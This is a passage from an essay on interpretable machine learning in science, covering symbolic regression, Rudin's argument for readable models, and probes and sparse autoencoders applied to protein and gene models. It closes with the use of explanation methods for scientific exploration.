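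When the search finds the right form, the formula can stay accurate well beyond the range of the data. Kahlmeyer and colleagues illustrate this with an object cooling in a room. They fitted a polynomial to its temperature over the first 35 minutes. The polynomial fitted those data excellently but predicted that the object would later become colder than the room. PySR's formula stayed much closer to the true law, in which the object's temperature approaches that of the room and goes no lower.

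Researchers can also use a formula in further calculations. *New Closed-Form Approximations in Statistical Mechanics Obtained by Symbolic Regression* (2026) gives this as a reason for using Operon, a symbolic regression program that produces a range of candidate expressions. Researchers can then pick one that is accurate enough and simple enough for algebra.

Kepler's formula was readable as soon as he published it in 1619, but he could not explain why the power was 1.5. Newton could, in 1687. A planet moving in a circle of radius r with period P accelerates towards the Sun at a rate of 4π²r/P². If gravity causes that acceleration, it must equal GM/r², where M is the Sun's mass and G sets the strength of gravity. Rearranging gives

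P² = 4π²r³ / (GM)

The power of 1.5 therefore follows from the way gravity weakens with distance. The derivation also shows that the constant depends on the mass at the centre, so Jupiter's moons obey the same law with a different constant. Kepler's formula shows neither fact, but it gave Newton something definite to explain. Cranmer notes that Planck's law of radiation, which helped to inspire quantum mechanics, also began as a formula fitted to data.

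Computers have since repeated some of these discoveries. A program called BACON rediscovered Kepler's third law in the 1970s from idealised data. In 2022 Pablo Lemos, Cranmer and others trained a neural network on 30 years of data to predict the motions of the Sun, planets and large moons. They then used symbolic regression to find a formula for the forces the network had learned, and the formula was Newton's law of gravitation. They had not given the network the masses of the planets and moons, which it also inferred accurately.

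A rediscovery is a good test of the method, because the right answer is known, but it adds nothing to physics. In 2020 Cranmer and other colleagues had used a similar procedure to find a new formula, which predicts the density of dark matter around a halo from the masses and positions of neighbouring halos. To test it, they repeated the procedure without the densest fifth of the halos and then made predictions for those. The network's average error more than doubled, from 0.063 to 0.142, while the formula's rose only from 0.081 to 0.089, making the formula more accurate than the network on unfamiliar halos. All the halos came from simulations, so the test does not show that the formula holds for real dark matter.

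### Networks with known physics built in

If a short formula is not enough, a designer can use a neural network but restrict it to behaviour that physics allows. For example, the network can be designed to classify a galaxy the same way however the image is rotated. Gambhir and colleagues consider such networks easier to connect to known science than ordinary ones, but still much harder to interpret than a formula.

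Climate scientists are used to models that nobody can read as a whole. A physics-based climate model contains more code than one person can know. O’Loughlin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Moving beyond post hoc explainable artificial intelligence*, argue that scientists trust such models partly because they can often trace a success or failure to a particular component. They distinguish three kinds of understanding:

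- Instrumental understanding means knowing how well a model performs on a test.
- Statistical understanding means knowing how its outputs depend on its inputs, which attributions can provide.
- Component-level understanding means knowing which part of the model is responsible for what it does.

In 1995, for instance, climate scientists noticed that their atmospheric models implied a northward flow of ocean heat in the Southern Hemisphere, which is the wrong direction. They suspected the models' representation of clouds. When they replaced the simulated effects of clouds on radiation with observations, the implied flow was towards the pole.

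O'Loughlin and colleagues want climate scientists to build neural networks that allow the same kind of diagnosis. One of their examples comes from Tom Beucler and others, who trained three networks to imitate convection, the rising and sinking of air, in a climate simulation. The first network had no constraints. Training penalized the second whenever its outputs broke the laws of conservation of energy and water. The third had special layers that forced its outputs to obey those laws. In a climate like the one in the training data, the unconstrained network was the most accurate. In a climate 4°C warmer, both of the others were more accurate than it was. A measure of how badly a network broke the laws averaged about 300,000 for the unconstrained network in the warmer climate, and about 0.000000002 for the network with the special layers.

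The network with the penalty also did well in the warmer climate, so the special layers weren't essential for accuracy. Their advantage is that scientists know why the third network conserves energy and that it will do so in any climate.

Understanding a model's components can help researchers repair it. One weather-forecasting network became unstable in forecasts more than about ten days ahead. Its designers traced the problem to a Fourier transform, which treats the map as a flat sheet whose opposite edges join up. Because the Earth is round, the mathematics broke down near the poles. Boris Bonev and others replaced the transform with a version designed for spheres, and the new network stayed stable for up to a year. O'Loughlin and colleagues think attributions would have been of little use here, because they only relate inputs to outputs.

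The forecasting network is still opaque in most respects under this approach, and a scientist who knows what one layer does may be unable to say why the network predicts a particular storm. Components also interact, in networks as in traditional climate models, so an error may not come from any single component. O'Loughlin and colleagues accept these limits, and add that a well-established statistical relationship can be more valuable than knowing what one component does.

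### Rudin's case against explaining opaque models

Rudin argues that people should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of trying to explain opaque ones. An explanation that agrees with a model 90% of the time is wrong for one case in ten, and users who can't tell which cases those are have little reason to trust it. An explanation may also leave out too much. In Rudin's example, the heat maps for a photograph of a dog look almost the same for the label "Siberian husky" as for "transverse flute". They show which parts of the image the network uses but not how it uses them.

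Some of her objections apply mainly to courts and hospitals. COMPAS leaves out the seriousness of the current charge. Judges are supposed to account for it themselves, but many may not know this. The COMPAS form also has more than 130 entries, so a typing error rate of 1% would put at least one mistake in most defendants' forms.

The part of her argument that matters most to scientists comes from work on New York's electricity grid. Starting in 2007, her team tried to predict fires and explosions in manholes from messy records that went back to the nineteenth century. On any fixed version of the data, the algorithms they tried differed in performance by at most 1%. But the power company's engineers could read the simple models, and their comments helped the team find errors in the data and false assumptions about how it was produced. Correcting these improved the predictions significantly.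 Much scientific data is also messy, and a biologist who can read a model may notice an impossible result that an accuracy score would not reveal.

Rudin acknowledges that interpretable models take more work. Someone who knows the field has to decide what counts as readable and prepare suitable inputs, and the computation is harder. She thinks the effort is worthwhile when mistakes have serious consequences.

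### Does readability cost accuracy?

Rudin argues that a readable model need not be less accurate when the data comes in tables with meaningful columns. Her explanation starts from what Leo Breiman named the Rashomon effect, which is that many datasets allow a large number of different models that are about equally accurate. If there are enough of them, at least one is probably simple.

Noise increases the number of good models. When an outcome is partly random, such as which patients will fall ill, even the best model will make many mistakes, and many others will do almost as well. A complicated curve that fits the data will have smoother curves close to it, and some of those will be simple enough to read. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) reports that researchers have proved part of this in specific cases, namely that noisy processes tend to allow many equally accurate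 models. The link between having many such models and having simple ones among them is a correlation.

Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores, described the same pattern to Breiman in 2001. His models with 27 to 36 inputs all performed equally well on new customers, and an additive scorecard slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 weights. Breiman thought this was an exception, but Rudin thinks it is the norm. She thinks Breiman saw a conflict between accuracy and simplicity because the simple models of his day were linear models and CART trees.

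Gambhir and colleagues describe a fundamental trade-off between interpretability and expressivity, the range of functions that a type of model can represent. Nobody expects to write the Standard Model of particle physics as a few elementary functions, for example. Gambhir and colleagues advise scientists to choose the most interpretable model that is expressive enough for the problem.

These positions are compatible because expressivity is a property of a type of model, while accuracy also depends on the data. An additive model can represent fewer functions than a neural network, but this reduces its accuracy only if the inputs interact and the data is clean enough to reveal the interactions. Rudin agrees that her argument is weaker for problems with little noise. In image recognition, for example, the same photograph always has the same correct label, and complex networks have far outperformed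 simple models. Simulations in physics also produce data with very little noise, so physicists who build emulators have good reason to worry about expressivity.

Recent comparisons on tables of data mostly find small differences in performance between opaque and interpretable models. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) compares an opaque model with an additive one using AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random positive case than to a random negative one. The opaque model reached 0.917 and the additive model 0.900. The paper considers this a real loss, and its recommendation is almost the opposite of Rudin's. The predictors it built from explanations of the opaque model lost little accuracy, so a researcher could keep the opaque model and still see most of what the additive one would have shown.

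*XNNTab* (2025) presents an interpretable neural network for tabular data. It beat other interpretable models on nearly all the datasets tested. It did slightly worse than two popular methods that combine many decision trees on one dataset, and equalled every opaque model in the main comparison on two others. According to *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026), additive models remain competitive with neural networks on tabular data, particularly small datasets, but fall behind when several inputs interact at once.

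*The Standard Interpretable Model* (Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues, 2026) makes the boldest claim, that the trade-off is an artefact of how people design models. It reports interpretable language models that match equivalent opaque ones. It defines a model as interpretable if it uses concepts as its users do, those concepts determine its output, and it combines them in ways simple enough for users to follow. Such a model offers much more than an ordinary network does, but something different from a one-line formula.

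A scientist can learn from comparing the accuracy of an opaque model with that of an additive one. If the two perform equally well, the additive curves probably capture most of the pattern in the data. If the opaque model does clearly better on new cases, it is using something the curves leave out, perhaps an interaction worth looking for. Rudin also accepts opaque models as a way to find out how much accuracy is possible.

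### Readable models can still be wrong

In the eighteenth century, astronomers noticed that the planets' distances from the Sun, in multiples of the Earth's distance, roughly followed the formula 0.4 + 0.3 × 2ⁿ, with n = 0 for Venus, 1 for the Earth, 2 for Mars and so on. Mercury needed an exception. This rule, known as the Titius–Bode law, gave 19.6 for Uranus, which William Herschel discovered in 1781 and whose true distance is 19.2. It also gave 2.8 for a gap between Mars and Jupiter, where Giuseppe Piazzi found the dwarf planet Ceres in 1801. But it gave 38.8 for Neptune, discovered in 1846, and the true distance is 30.1. The law was as readable as Kepler's and had passed two impressive tests, yet most astronomers now regard it as a coincidence or at best a rough regularity.

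The existence of many good models makes this problem worse for anyone who wants to learn how nature works. If a dataset allows many accurate models, it may allow several readable ones that give different accounts of what is going on. Breiman originally made this point against statisticians who drew conclusions about mechanisms from a single well-fitting model. Rudin agrees, and to learn about causes she prefers to measure how important each input is across all the good models, or to compare cases that are nearly identical except for the suspected cause. She also says that a model can be interpretable without being causal, since past crimes, for example, help predict future ones without causing them.

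An input in a readable model may therefore be a proxy for the real cause. A small decision tree that predicted scurvy from weeks at sea would be just as misleading about the cause as the network. The tree makes it easy to see that weeks at sea is an input, but a physician still has to recognise that it is a proxy.

Readability also depends on what people supply to the model. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, as reported by Wetzel and colleagues, disputes the common assumption that linear models are automatically interpretable. A doctor learns little from a sum of five terms if each term is an obscure statistical combination of 50 measurements. The length of a formula also depends on which symbols the designer allows. Cranmer gives the example of the dilogarithm, a function that particle physicists see often but that would puzzle most people who study fluids.

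Kepler's law is short because its inputs are distances and periods. The astronomer Tycho Brahe had recorded where the planets appeared in the sky from a moving Earth, and Kepler spent years working out the orbits before he had distances to compare. Lemos and colleagues also supplied some of the physics, building Newton's second and third laws of motion into their network before it learned the law of gravitation. For a photograph or a string of DNA, scientists often don't know which quantities would make a short formula possible.

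## Can the inside of a trained network show what it has learned about nature?

When scientists don't know which quantities belong in a formula, they can train a network on raw data and then look inside it for the quantities it uses. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of a trained network's internal features and computations. It doesn't fit neatly on either side of the engineers' division, because nobody designed the network to be readable, but researchers study its internal workings instead of relying only on how its outputs respond to its inputs.

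Looking inside a network could help show how it works or what it has learned. Boge, who drew this distinction in 2022, considers the two questions independent because researchers can investigate either one using variables unrelated to the other. For example, when Ravid Schwartz-Ziv and Naftali Tishby applied the information bottleneck framework, their data were dots on a sphere. The dots could have represented anything, so the results were about training, not nature.

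Scientists who want to learn about nature mostly need to know what a network has learned. In 2014 Pierre Baldi and colleagues trained a deep network on simulated particle collisions. It did nearly as well with basic measurements alone as when they added quantities that physicists calculate from those measurements, such as the mass of a particle that had decayed. Simpler algorithms did much worse without the calculated quantities. The deep network had evidently found something equivalent to them, but its accuracy did not show what that was.

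### Removing information from the data

Physicists can sometimes find out what a network has learned without examining its insides. Chang, Cohen and Ostdiek (2017), in *What is the Machine Learning?*, tested one such method, data planing, named after the woodworking technique for smoothing a surface. They simulated proton collisions that each produced an electron and its antiparticle, a positron. The pair came from a hypothetical heavy particle, the Z′, in some collisions and from a photon in the others. The network received only the energy and momentum of the electron and positron, and had to classify each pair as coming from a Z′ or a photon.

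In the simplest version of the problem, the only useful clue is the mass m of whatever produced the pair. In units where the speed of light is 1,

m² = (E₁ + E₂)² − |p₁ + p₂|²

where E₁ and E₂ are the two energies, and p₁ and p₂ are the momenta, which have directions as well as sizes. If the electron and positron fly off in opposite directions with 500 GeV of energy each, their momenta cancel and the mass is 1,000 GeV, which is the mass of the Z′. If they fly off in the same direction with the same energies, the mass is almost zero.

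Nobody gave the network this formula, but its AUC was 0.9885, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is random guessing. Adding the mass as an input raised the AUC only to 0.9890.

Chang and colleagues then removed the information about mass. They sorted the Z′ collisions into narrow ranges of mass and weighted each collision by 1 divided by the number in its range. If one range contains 50,000 collisions and another 500, the weights are 1/50,000 and 1/500, so the two ranges count equally. They did the same for the photon collisions, so both kinds were spread evenly across all masses. A new network trained on the weighted data scored 0.494, which is no better than guessing.

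Nothing else in the data could separate the two kinds of collision, so the original network must have been using the mass or something that varies with it. The argument would be weaker if the score had fallen only partway, because planing shows what information the data contain, and a network might not use all of it.

A second version of the Z′ could be identified by more than its mass. With the mass planed away, a simple linear model still scored 0.627, and its outputs correlated strongly (0.90) with a measure of how fast the electron and positron move along the beam relative to each other. Planing away this measure as well reduced the score to about 0.53.

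Data planing requires a physicist to think of the right quantity first. Boge points out that researchers already understand the data well in benchmark studies like these. If a network detected an unknown particle, its success might depend on a quantity that physicists have no name for. They might then have to search the network itself for clues.

### Probes

A probe is a simple model that predicts a known property from a network's internal numbers. A biologist could use one to test whether a network trained on proteins encodes which amino acids are buried in a protein's core.

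1. The biologist runs the network on proteins of known shape and records what every neuron in one layer does for each amino acid.
2. A linear model learns to predict from those numbers whether the amino acid is buried.
3. The biologist tests this model, the probe, on new proteins.
4. The biologist repeats the procedure on a copy of the network with shuffled weights. Some amino acids are buried more often than others, so the probe may do fairly well even here. Only the improvement over this control reflects what the network has learned.

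The probe has to be simple because a powerful one could work out the property by itself.

A successful probe shows that information is present in a network, but not that the network uses it. *From conservation scores to language models*, a review of methods for interpreting genetic variants, gives a similar warning about attention weights, the numbers that set how much a network draws on one amino acid when it processes another. In protein networks, up to 63% of the strongest weights connected amino acids that are close together in the folded protein, compared with 1.3% expected by chance. The networks have learned something related to structure, but their predictions may not depend on it. Researchers can test whether they do by changing the relevant numbers inside a network and seeing whether its output changes.

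A probe also finds only what someone has decided to look for.

### Sparse autoencoders

Researchers can look for properties that nobody has thought of by examining neurons one at a time to see what each responds to. This often fails because a single neuron may respond to several unrelated things. Researchers think networks store more concepts than they have neurons by representing each concept as a pattern across many neurons, an arrangement known as superposition.

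Here is how two neurons could represent three properties of a protein:

| Property | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Zinc-binding site | 1 | 0 |
| Disulfide bond (a link between two parts of the chain) | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Signal that sends the protein to the cell's mitochondria | −0.5 | −0.87 |

Neuron 1 responds to all three properties, so a biologist who studied it alone would struggle to say what it represents. The arrangement works as long as the properties rarely occur together. If all three were present equally, the numbers would add up to zero and the information would be lost.

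A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that tries to recover such patterns without any labels. It learns to write the neurons' outputs, x, as a sum:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each d is a pattern across the neurons, each f is a number, zero or above, for how strongly that pattern is present, and b is a constant. Researchers call the patterns features. Training minimises

error in reproducing x + penalty × (f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

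Suppose the two neurons give −1 and 1.74. These outputs equal twice the pattern for a disulfide bond, so the values of f add up to 2. They also equal three times the disulfide pattern plus one each of the other two, in which case the values add up to 5. Both descriptions reproduce the outputs exactly, and the penalty selects the one with the smaller sum. Instead of using a penalty, some sparse autoencoders keep a fixed number of the strongest features and set the rest to zero.

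Researchers then have to work out what each feature means, usually by collecting the inputs that activate it most strongly and looking for what those inputs have in common. They also choose how many features the autoencoder can have, so the number it finds depends partly on that choice.

### Features in protein models

Protein models are a good place to try the method because biologists can check features against large databases of known biology. *InterPLM* (Simon and Zou, 2024) studied a small version of ESM-2, a protein language model that learns to fill in missing amino acids, much as a language model can fill in missing words. The model had six layers of 320 neurons each, and Simon and Zou trained sparse autoencoders with 10,240 features for each layer.

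They compared the features with 433 kinds of label in the protein database Swiss-Prot, such as binding sites and zinc fingers. A feature counted as a match if it was reasonably accurate when active and found a reasonable share of the labelled regions, on two separate sets of 25,000 proteins. In the best layer, 2,548 features matched a label, compared with at most 46 neurons in any layer. The features covered up to 143 kinds of label and the neurons up to 15.

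The scoring was lenient, since marking any part of a region counted as finding it. One feature marks just two amino acids in a region hundreds long. But Simon and Zou scored the neurons the same way, so the comparison is fair. They also shuffled ESM-2's weights and trained new autoencoders on the shuffled network. None of the new features matched any of the biological labels, although hundreds matched individual types of amino acid. This control matters because a sparse autoencoder can evidently find patterns in the raw data even when the network has learned nothing.

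Simon and Zou showed that some features also affect ESM-2's predictions. Collagen has the amino acid glycine at every third position. When Simon and Zou strengthened features for this pattern at a single glycine, ESM-2 gave glycine a higher probability at a hidden position three positions later. Features for glycine in general affected only the position where they were strengthened.

Sparse autoencoders describe what a layer contains but not how the network computes it. *Protein Circuit Tracing via Cross-layer Transcoders* (Tsui, Talreja and colleagues, 2026) tried to trace that computation in the same small version of ESM-2. Its method, ProtoMech, replaces part of each layer with an interpretable approximation that calculates the part's output from a limited number of active features in that layer and all earlier ones. The researchers then searched for a circuit, a small set of features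 that can do most of a particular task.

With all its features, the imitation retained about 89% of ESM-2's performance at assigning proteins to families and 82% at predicting how mutations affect a protein's function. Circuits of about 150 features, less than 1% of the total, retained 79% of the performance at assigning families. Some of their features match known biology. One responds to a sequence of three amino acids found in the active site of kinases, enzymes that attach phosphate groups to other molecules.

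The circuits are incomplete descriptions of ESM-2. The search stopped once a circuit recovered 70% of the original performance. The imitation also used the outputs of ESM-2's own attention, which carries information between amino acids, because replacing those too made it perform much worse. Like any surrogate, the imitation might sometimes compute the same answer in a different way.

Tsui and colleagues also used the circuits to design mutated proteins, which scored better than designs from rival methods in most comparisons. But the scores came from another network, so it is still unknown whether the proteins would work in a laboratory.

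### Networks as microscopes

*AI as Biology's Digital Microscope*, by AMIR Lab, the Georgia Tech group behind ProtoMech, proposes using networks to learn about the data they were trained on, as biologists use microscopes to learn about cells. An important difference, according to the group, is that scientists have understood the physics of their earlier instruments, but nobody knows how these networks work.

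That difference may matter less than it seems. People used microscopes for about two centuries before Ernst Abbe explained in the 1870s how they form finely detailed images. They could test a microscope by looking at things they already knew, and researchers can similarly test a network by checking whether a feature inside it matches a known binding site.

A more serious difference is that a microscope shows a specimen, whereas a network contains only what it learned from a dataset. Its features may reflect how the data were collected, for example if most of the proteins were bacterial or if laboratories handled their samples differently.

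Boge doubts that a trained network literally contains a model of nature. In his view, weights and neurons mean nothing until people interpret them, although interpreting them may help scientists build new models of their own. AMIR Lab acknowledges a related limit, that researchers can interpret features only as far as current biological knowledge allows. A feature for an unknown mechanism would match nothing in a database. Most of the features in ESM-2 match nothing in Swiss-Prot, and these may include both discoveries and meaningless features.

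Simon and Zou tried to interpret such features with a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They gave it examples of proteins that activated a feature to different degrees, and it wrote a description of the feature. It then used the description to predict how strongly other proteins would activate the feature, and its predictions typically had a correlation of 0.72 with the true values. In one case, the model identified a spiral structure that Swiss-Prot does not label. The method helps with structures that biologists have described somewhere, but a pattern nobody has described would be harder to put into words.

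### Genes that vary together and genes that control each other

A network that has learned a lot of recognisable biology may still not have learned what scientists most want to know. Geneformer and scGPT were each trained on records of gene activity in about 30 million single cells. Biologists would like to know whether such models have learned which genes control which others, or only which genes tend to be active together. Two genes that respond to the same signal will become more and less active together even if neither affects the other.

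In *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, Kendiukhov (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on every layer of Geneformer and scGPT. About half of the features in Geneformer (52%) and 31% of those in scGPT matched at least one entry in five databases of biological processes and interactions. Geneformer's features fell into groups such as cell division, immune signalling and metabolism.

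Kendiukhov's conclusion that Geneformer represents at least 82,525 biological concepts overstates the result. That figure is the number of autoencoder features that were ever active. The autoencoders had room for 82,944 features across the 18 layers, and nearly all of them were active at some point, so the total mostly reflects the autoencoders' size. The figure also counts each layer separately, and almost half the features matched nothing in the databases.

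The evidence that the features affect Geneformer's outputs is better. Kendiukhov switched off 50 labelled features, one at a time, and measured how much Geneformer's outputs changed. For the typical feature, the change was 2.36 times as large for genes connected with its label as for other genes. The same test on scGPT found no such difference, possibly because that test used placeholder values instead of real gene activity.

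Kendiukhov tested whether Geneformer had learned which genes control others, using leukaemia cells in which other researchers had turned down one gene at a time. Of the 100 genes tested, 48 make transcription factors, proteins that switch other genes on or off. If Geneformer had learned what a transcription factor controls, turning down its gene should mainly change features linked to the factor's known targets. At least one feature changed for 92 of the 100 genes, but the changes matched the known targets for only 3 of the 48 transcription factors.

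The autoencoders had been trained only on leukaemia cells, so they might have missed features that matter in other tissues. Kendiukhov therefore trained new ones on immune, kidney and lung cells as well. The number of matches rose to 5 out of 48, but none of the original three was among them, which suggests that many of the matches are due to chance. Kendiukhov concludes that the limitation lies in Geneformer itself.

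This is plausible but not certain. The database of known targets is incomplete, and turning down a gene changed only about 2.5 features on average, so there were few opportunities for a match. A different kind of autoencoder might also find something these missed. Kendiukhov did not run the test on scGPT.

### Accurate orbits without Newton's law

In biology, researchers often don't know what a network should have learned, but in physics they can choose a problem with a known answer. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the type of network used for language models, to predict where each planet in a solar system would be next. The training data were 10 million sequences of planetary positions from simulated solar systems. On solar systems it had not seen, the network accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position.

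Kepler could also predict orbits accurately. Newton's theory goes further because the masses, positions and velocities that determine a planet's path also determine other things, such as the force on the planet. Vafa and colleagues reasoned that a network that had learned Newton's mechanics should need only a few examples to learn a new task that depends on those quantities.

They first trained the network further on the gravitational forces in our own solar system, giving it 1% of the true values, and it predicted the rest poorly. They then trained it to predict the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems and applied it to five new samples of solar systems. For each sample, they used the symbolic regression program PySR to find a formula relating the network's predictions to the two masses and the distance between them. PySR found a different formula for each sample, and none resembled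 Newton's law of gravity. Three of the formulas left out distance and depended on only one of the masses, including one that made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)). A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities gave Newton's law every time.

Vafa and colleagues also created 100 small tasks whose answers depended in simple ways on the masses, positions and velocities. The network often gave similar answers for planets in very different states and different answers for planets in nearly the same state. They conclude that the network behaves as if it uses separate rules of thumb for different tasks.

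The force test may have been somewhat unfair, because the comparison model was given the planet's mass, while the network could learn little about it from positions. A planet's mass hardly affects its orbit around a much heavier sun. But that difference does not explain why distance was missing from three of the formulas.

Vafa and colleagues tested the network's behaviour but did not examine its internal representations. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), which investigates why the network failed, says they found that gravitational forces do not emerge in those representations. That goes beyond what they tested, because a probe might still find information about forces in the network even if the network does not use that information on new tasks.

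Something like this seems to happen with the board game Othello. Other researchers had used probes to recover the position of the pieces from inside networks trained only on lists of moves. Vafa and colleagues gave such networks new tasks in which the answer depended only on the board, so a good network should give the same answer for two games that had reached the same board. On a measure of this, where 1 is perfect, the trained transformer scored 0.70 and an untrained one 0.71. When they trained another type of network to reconstruct the board, its reconstructions often had pieces wrong but still implied the correct legal moves.

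These networks seem to have learned little beyond what their original tasks required. A player can list the legal moves without remembering every piece, and an astronomer can extend an ellipse without knowing about forces. Similarly, Geneformer may be able to fill in a cell's gene activity from the genes that vary together, without learning which genes control the others. Kendiukhov suggests also training such models on data from experiments that alter genes.

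Building in some physics can also help, as it did for Lemos and colleagues when they recovered Newton's law of gravitation.

### Rediscoveries and new candidates

Most of the biology that researchers have found inside these networks was already known, partly because they identify features by matching them to existing databases. For example, researchers found evolutionary relationships inside Evo 2, a model trained on DNA. The model learned them without being given a family tree of species, but biologists already work out such trees by comparing DNA sequences.

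Some findings are missing from one database but already known to biologists. Simon and Zou noticed that a feature for the Nudix box, a short sequence found in certain enzymes, was strongly active on a protein that Swiss-Prot did not label as having one, although another database, InterPro, did. They also used a feature to propose binding sites in a family of bacterial enzymes where Swiss-Prot lists none, and they say these sites still need to be validated.

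*Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* presents a similar mixture. Nanobodies are small antibody fragments, and some stay folded at higher temperatures than others. The features linked to stability included disulfide bonds, which biologists knew about, and amino acids that nobody had previously identified as stabilising. Biologists could test whether these amino acids stabilise the nanobody by replacing them and measuring the temperature at which it unfolds.

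The most ambitious claim comes from *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*, by Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of AI models. Goodfire worked on Pleiades, a model that the company Prima Mente developed and trained on DNA and methylation, chemical marks on DNA that help control genes. Prima Mente had used Pleiades to detect Alzheimer's disease from the DNA fragments that dying cells release into the blood, training the detector on samples from 81 people.

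Goodfire's researchers expected the detector to rely on methylation, which earlier studies had linked to the disease. Probes showed that Pleiades encoded both the methylation and the length of each fragment, but they did not show which of these the detector used. A sparse autoencoder, combined with attributions, then showed that nine features accounted for most of the detector's performance, and all nine were strongly correlated with length.

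They then built a readable model that used only fragment lengths, choosing 11 measurements from 2,478 candidates. On 25 people from a separate study, its AUC was 0.78, compared with 0.55 for a similar model based on methylation. Adding methylation and estimates of which cells the fragments came from raised the AUC to 0.84. The combined model could not identify Parkinson's disease (AUC 0.51), so it may be detecting something specific to Alzheimer's.

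Goodfire's *Life Sciences* page calls this the first major finding in the natural sciences to come from reverse-engineering a foundation model, a large model that people can adapt to many tasks. The evidence does not yet support such a strong claim. With only 25 people, the 95% confidence interval is 0.56 to 0.95 for the fragment-length model and 0.29 to 0.79 for the methylation model. The intervals overlap so much that fragment length might not be the better predictor.

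Goodfire also says that fragment length might predict the diagnosis because of how the data were collected rather than because of the disease. Testing on a separate study makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. Goodfire reports that validation in larger groups is under way. Even if the result holds, biologists would still need experiments to find out whether Alzheimer's changes how DNA breaks up, and why.

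## Why treat scientific exploration as a goal of its own?

Goodfire's finding about DNA fragments explains very little about Alzheimer's disease and may turn out to be wrong, but it is quite useful as exploration because it has already given biologists something definite to measure in more patients. Zednik and Boelsen think post-hoc explanation has an "invaluable but hitherto unrecognized role" in research of this kind.

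Their account of exploration draws on the philosopher Axel Gelfert and includes four things it can do:

- It can supply a starting point. A ship's surgeon who notices that scurvy appears only on long voyages doesn't know the cause but has somewhere to look for it.
- It can supply a proof of principle, which shows that something is possible. Schelling's grid showed that mild preferences about neighbours are enough to produce segregation.
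- It can supply a potential explanation, such as the old idea that scurvy is a kind of rotting that acids can halt.
- It can show whether a target is suitable for study. If surgeons wrote "scurvy" in their logs for several different diseases, it would be a mistake to look for one cause of all the cases.

One piece of research may do several of these at once.

Radoslaw Cichy and Daniel Kaiser, among others, had already discussed how scientists can explore with neural networks. Zednik and Boelsen claim that explaining a network contributes something more. Suppose a network accurately predicts diabetes from medical records. Even without an explanation, its accuracy is a proof of principle that the records contain enough information to predict the disease. But the predictions don't show which entries matter, so they give a researcher little idea of what to study next.

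This may be why the three uses that Zednik and Boelsen describe cover every item on the list except proof of principle. They also limit their argument to models that explanation methods can make transparent, and leave open how many such models exist. That is a large qualification, because the methods often disagree about the same network.

### Finding out what a model is a model of

Sullivan used Deep Patient as an example of link uncertainty, because its predictions may depend partly on which patients doctors choose to test. Zednik and Boelsen agree that this limits what medical scientists can learn from the model. But they consider link uncertainty a kind of opacity, so they think explanation methods can reduce it.

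Zednik and Boelsen take Sullivan's claim that opacity does little harm to be about ignorance of how a model is written in code. Programmers deliberately hide these details, because software is easier to manage when each part can be used without knowing how it works inside. Zednik and Boelsen agree that most scientists can do without the details, but scientists do need to know which features of the world the model has learned to track. They argue that not knowing this is also a kind of opacity, and that it is what Sullivan calls link uncertainty.

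Heat maps and SHAP can help researchers see which inputs a model relies on. A dermatologist can check whether a network that detects melanoma responds to the features of a melanoma or to freckles. A medical researcher can ask whether Deep Patient's predictions of type 2 diabetes depend more on weight and family background or on age. If the most important input is one that nobody has connected with the disease, the researcher may have found something new. Sullivan recommends heat maps for checking whether a model is suitable, but Zednik and Boelsen think she overlooks their use in discovering patterns.

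The claim that link uncertainty is a kind of opacity isn't always true. Anyone could follow the rules of Schelling's model, but it was still uncertain whether the model had much to do with real cities. Zednik and Boelsen don't rely much on the claim, which they call little more than a verbal clarification. Their practical point still holds, because researchers can hardly gather evidence for the link between a network and a disease until they know what the network responds to.

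SHAP can show that age affects a prediction, but not whether it should. Zednik and Boelsen count age as a bad reason for predicting diabetes because they regard the correlation as spurious. A doctor might disagree, since the risk of type 2 diabetes rises with age. Doctors know enough about diabetes to argue the point, but nobody has comparable knowledge about an input that has never come up in connection with the disease. So researchers will find it hardest to tell real patterns from spurious ones in the cases most interesting for exploration.

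Deep Patient is also an odd choice of example because it did unexpectedly badly on uncomplicated diabetes. Zednik and Boelsen describe what SHAP might reveal about the model but report no results.

Even a disappointing result could still be useful. Suppose SHAP showed that Deep Patient's predictions depend mainly on whether a doctor had ordered a blood-sugar test. The model would then be partly a model of how doctors decide whom to test. A researcher could remove the test from the inputs and retrain the model, or could study doctors' decisions in their own right. The published version of Zednik and Boelsen's *Scientific Exploration and Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022) describes this use as refining target phenomena in medical science.

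Graff (2025), in *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*, objects to saying that these methods reveal a model's reasons. Some philosophers think a person's reasons are states that cause or dispose them to act and that involve attitudes about what ought to be done. Others think that giving someone's reasons means showing why a decision looked right from that person's point of view, which assumes the person has concerns and beliefs we can recognise. Graff argues that opaque models fit neither account, and that people who hear about a model's reasons may come to rely on it too much. It would be better to treat the outputs of these methods as causal explanations of what the model did.

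Graff is probably right, but this barely affects Zednik and Boelsen's proposals, because by "reasons" they mean only the features that a model tracks. The proposals work just as well if a researcher says that weight influenced the prediction. That wording also makes it harder to forget that researchers still have to find out whether weight influences the disease.

### Suggesting what might cause a disease

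Zednik and Boelsen accept that SHAP and heat maps can't distinguish causes from correlations, so they turn to counterfactual explanations to do this. Their example is the Counterfactory, a tool the company neurocat was developing. Its users can choose how far the altered input may be from the real one and how many entries may change.

This is based on a familiar test for causes. Striking a match is causally relevant to its catching fire if, with the same temperature and oxygen, it would not have caught fire without being struck. The test works for a bank's credit-scoring model because the model sets the score. If the tool finds that a higher income would improve a customer's score, a higher income will improve it. But Deep Patient only predicts who will get diabetes, so even if the tool finds that losing weight would lower a patient's predicted risk, losing weight might not lower the actual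 risk.

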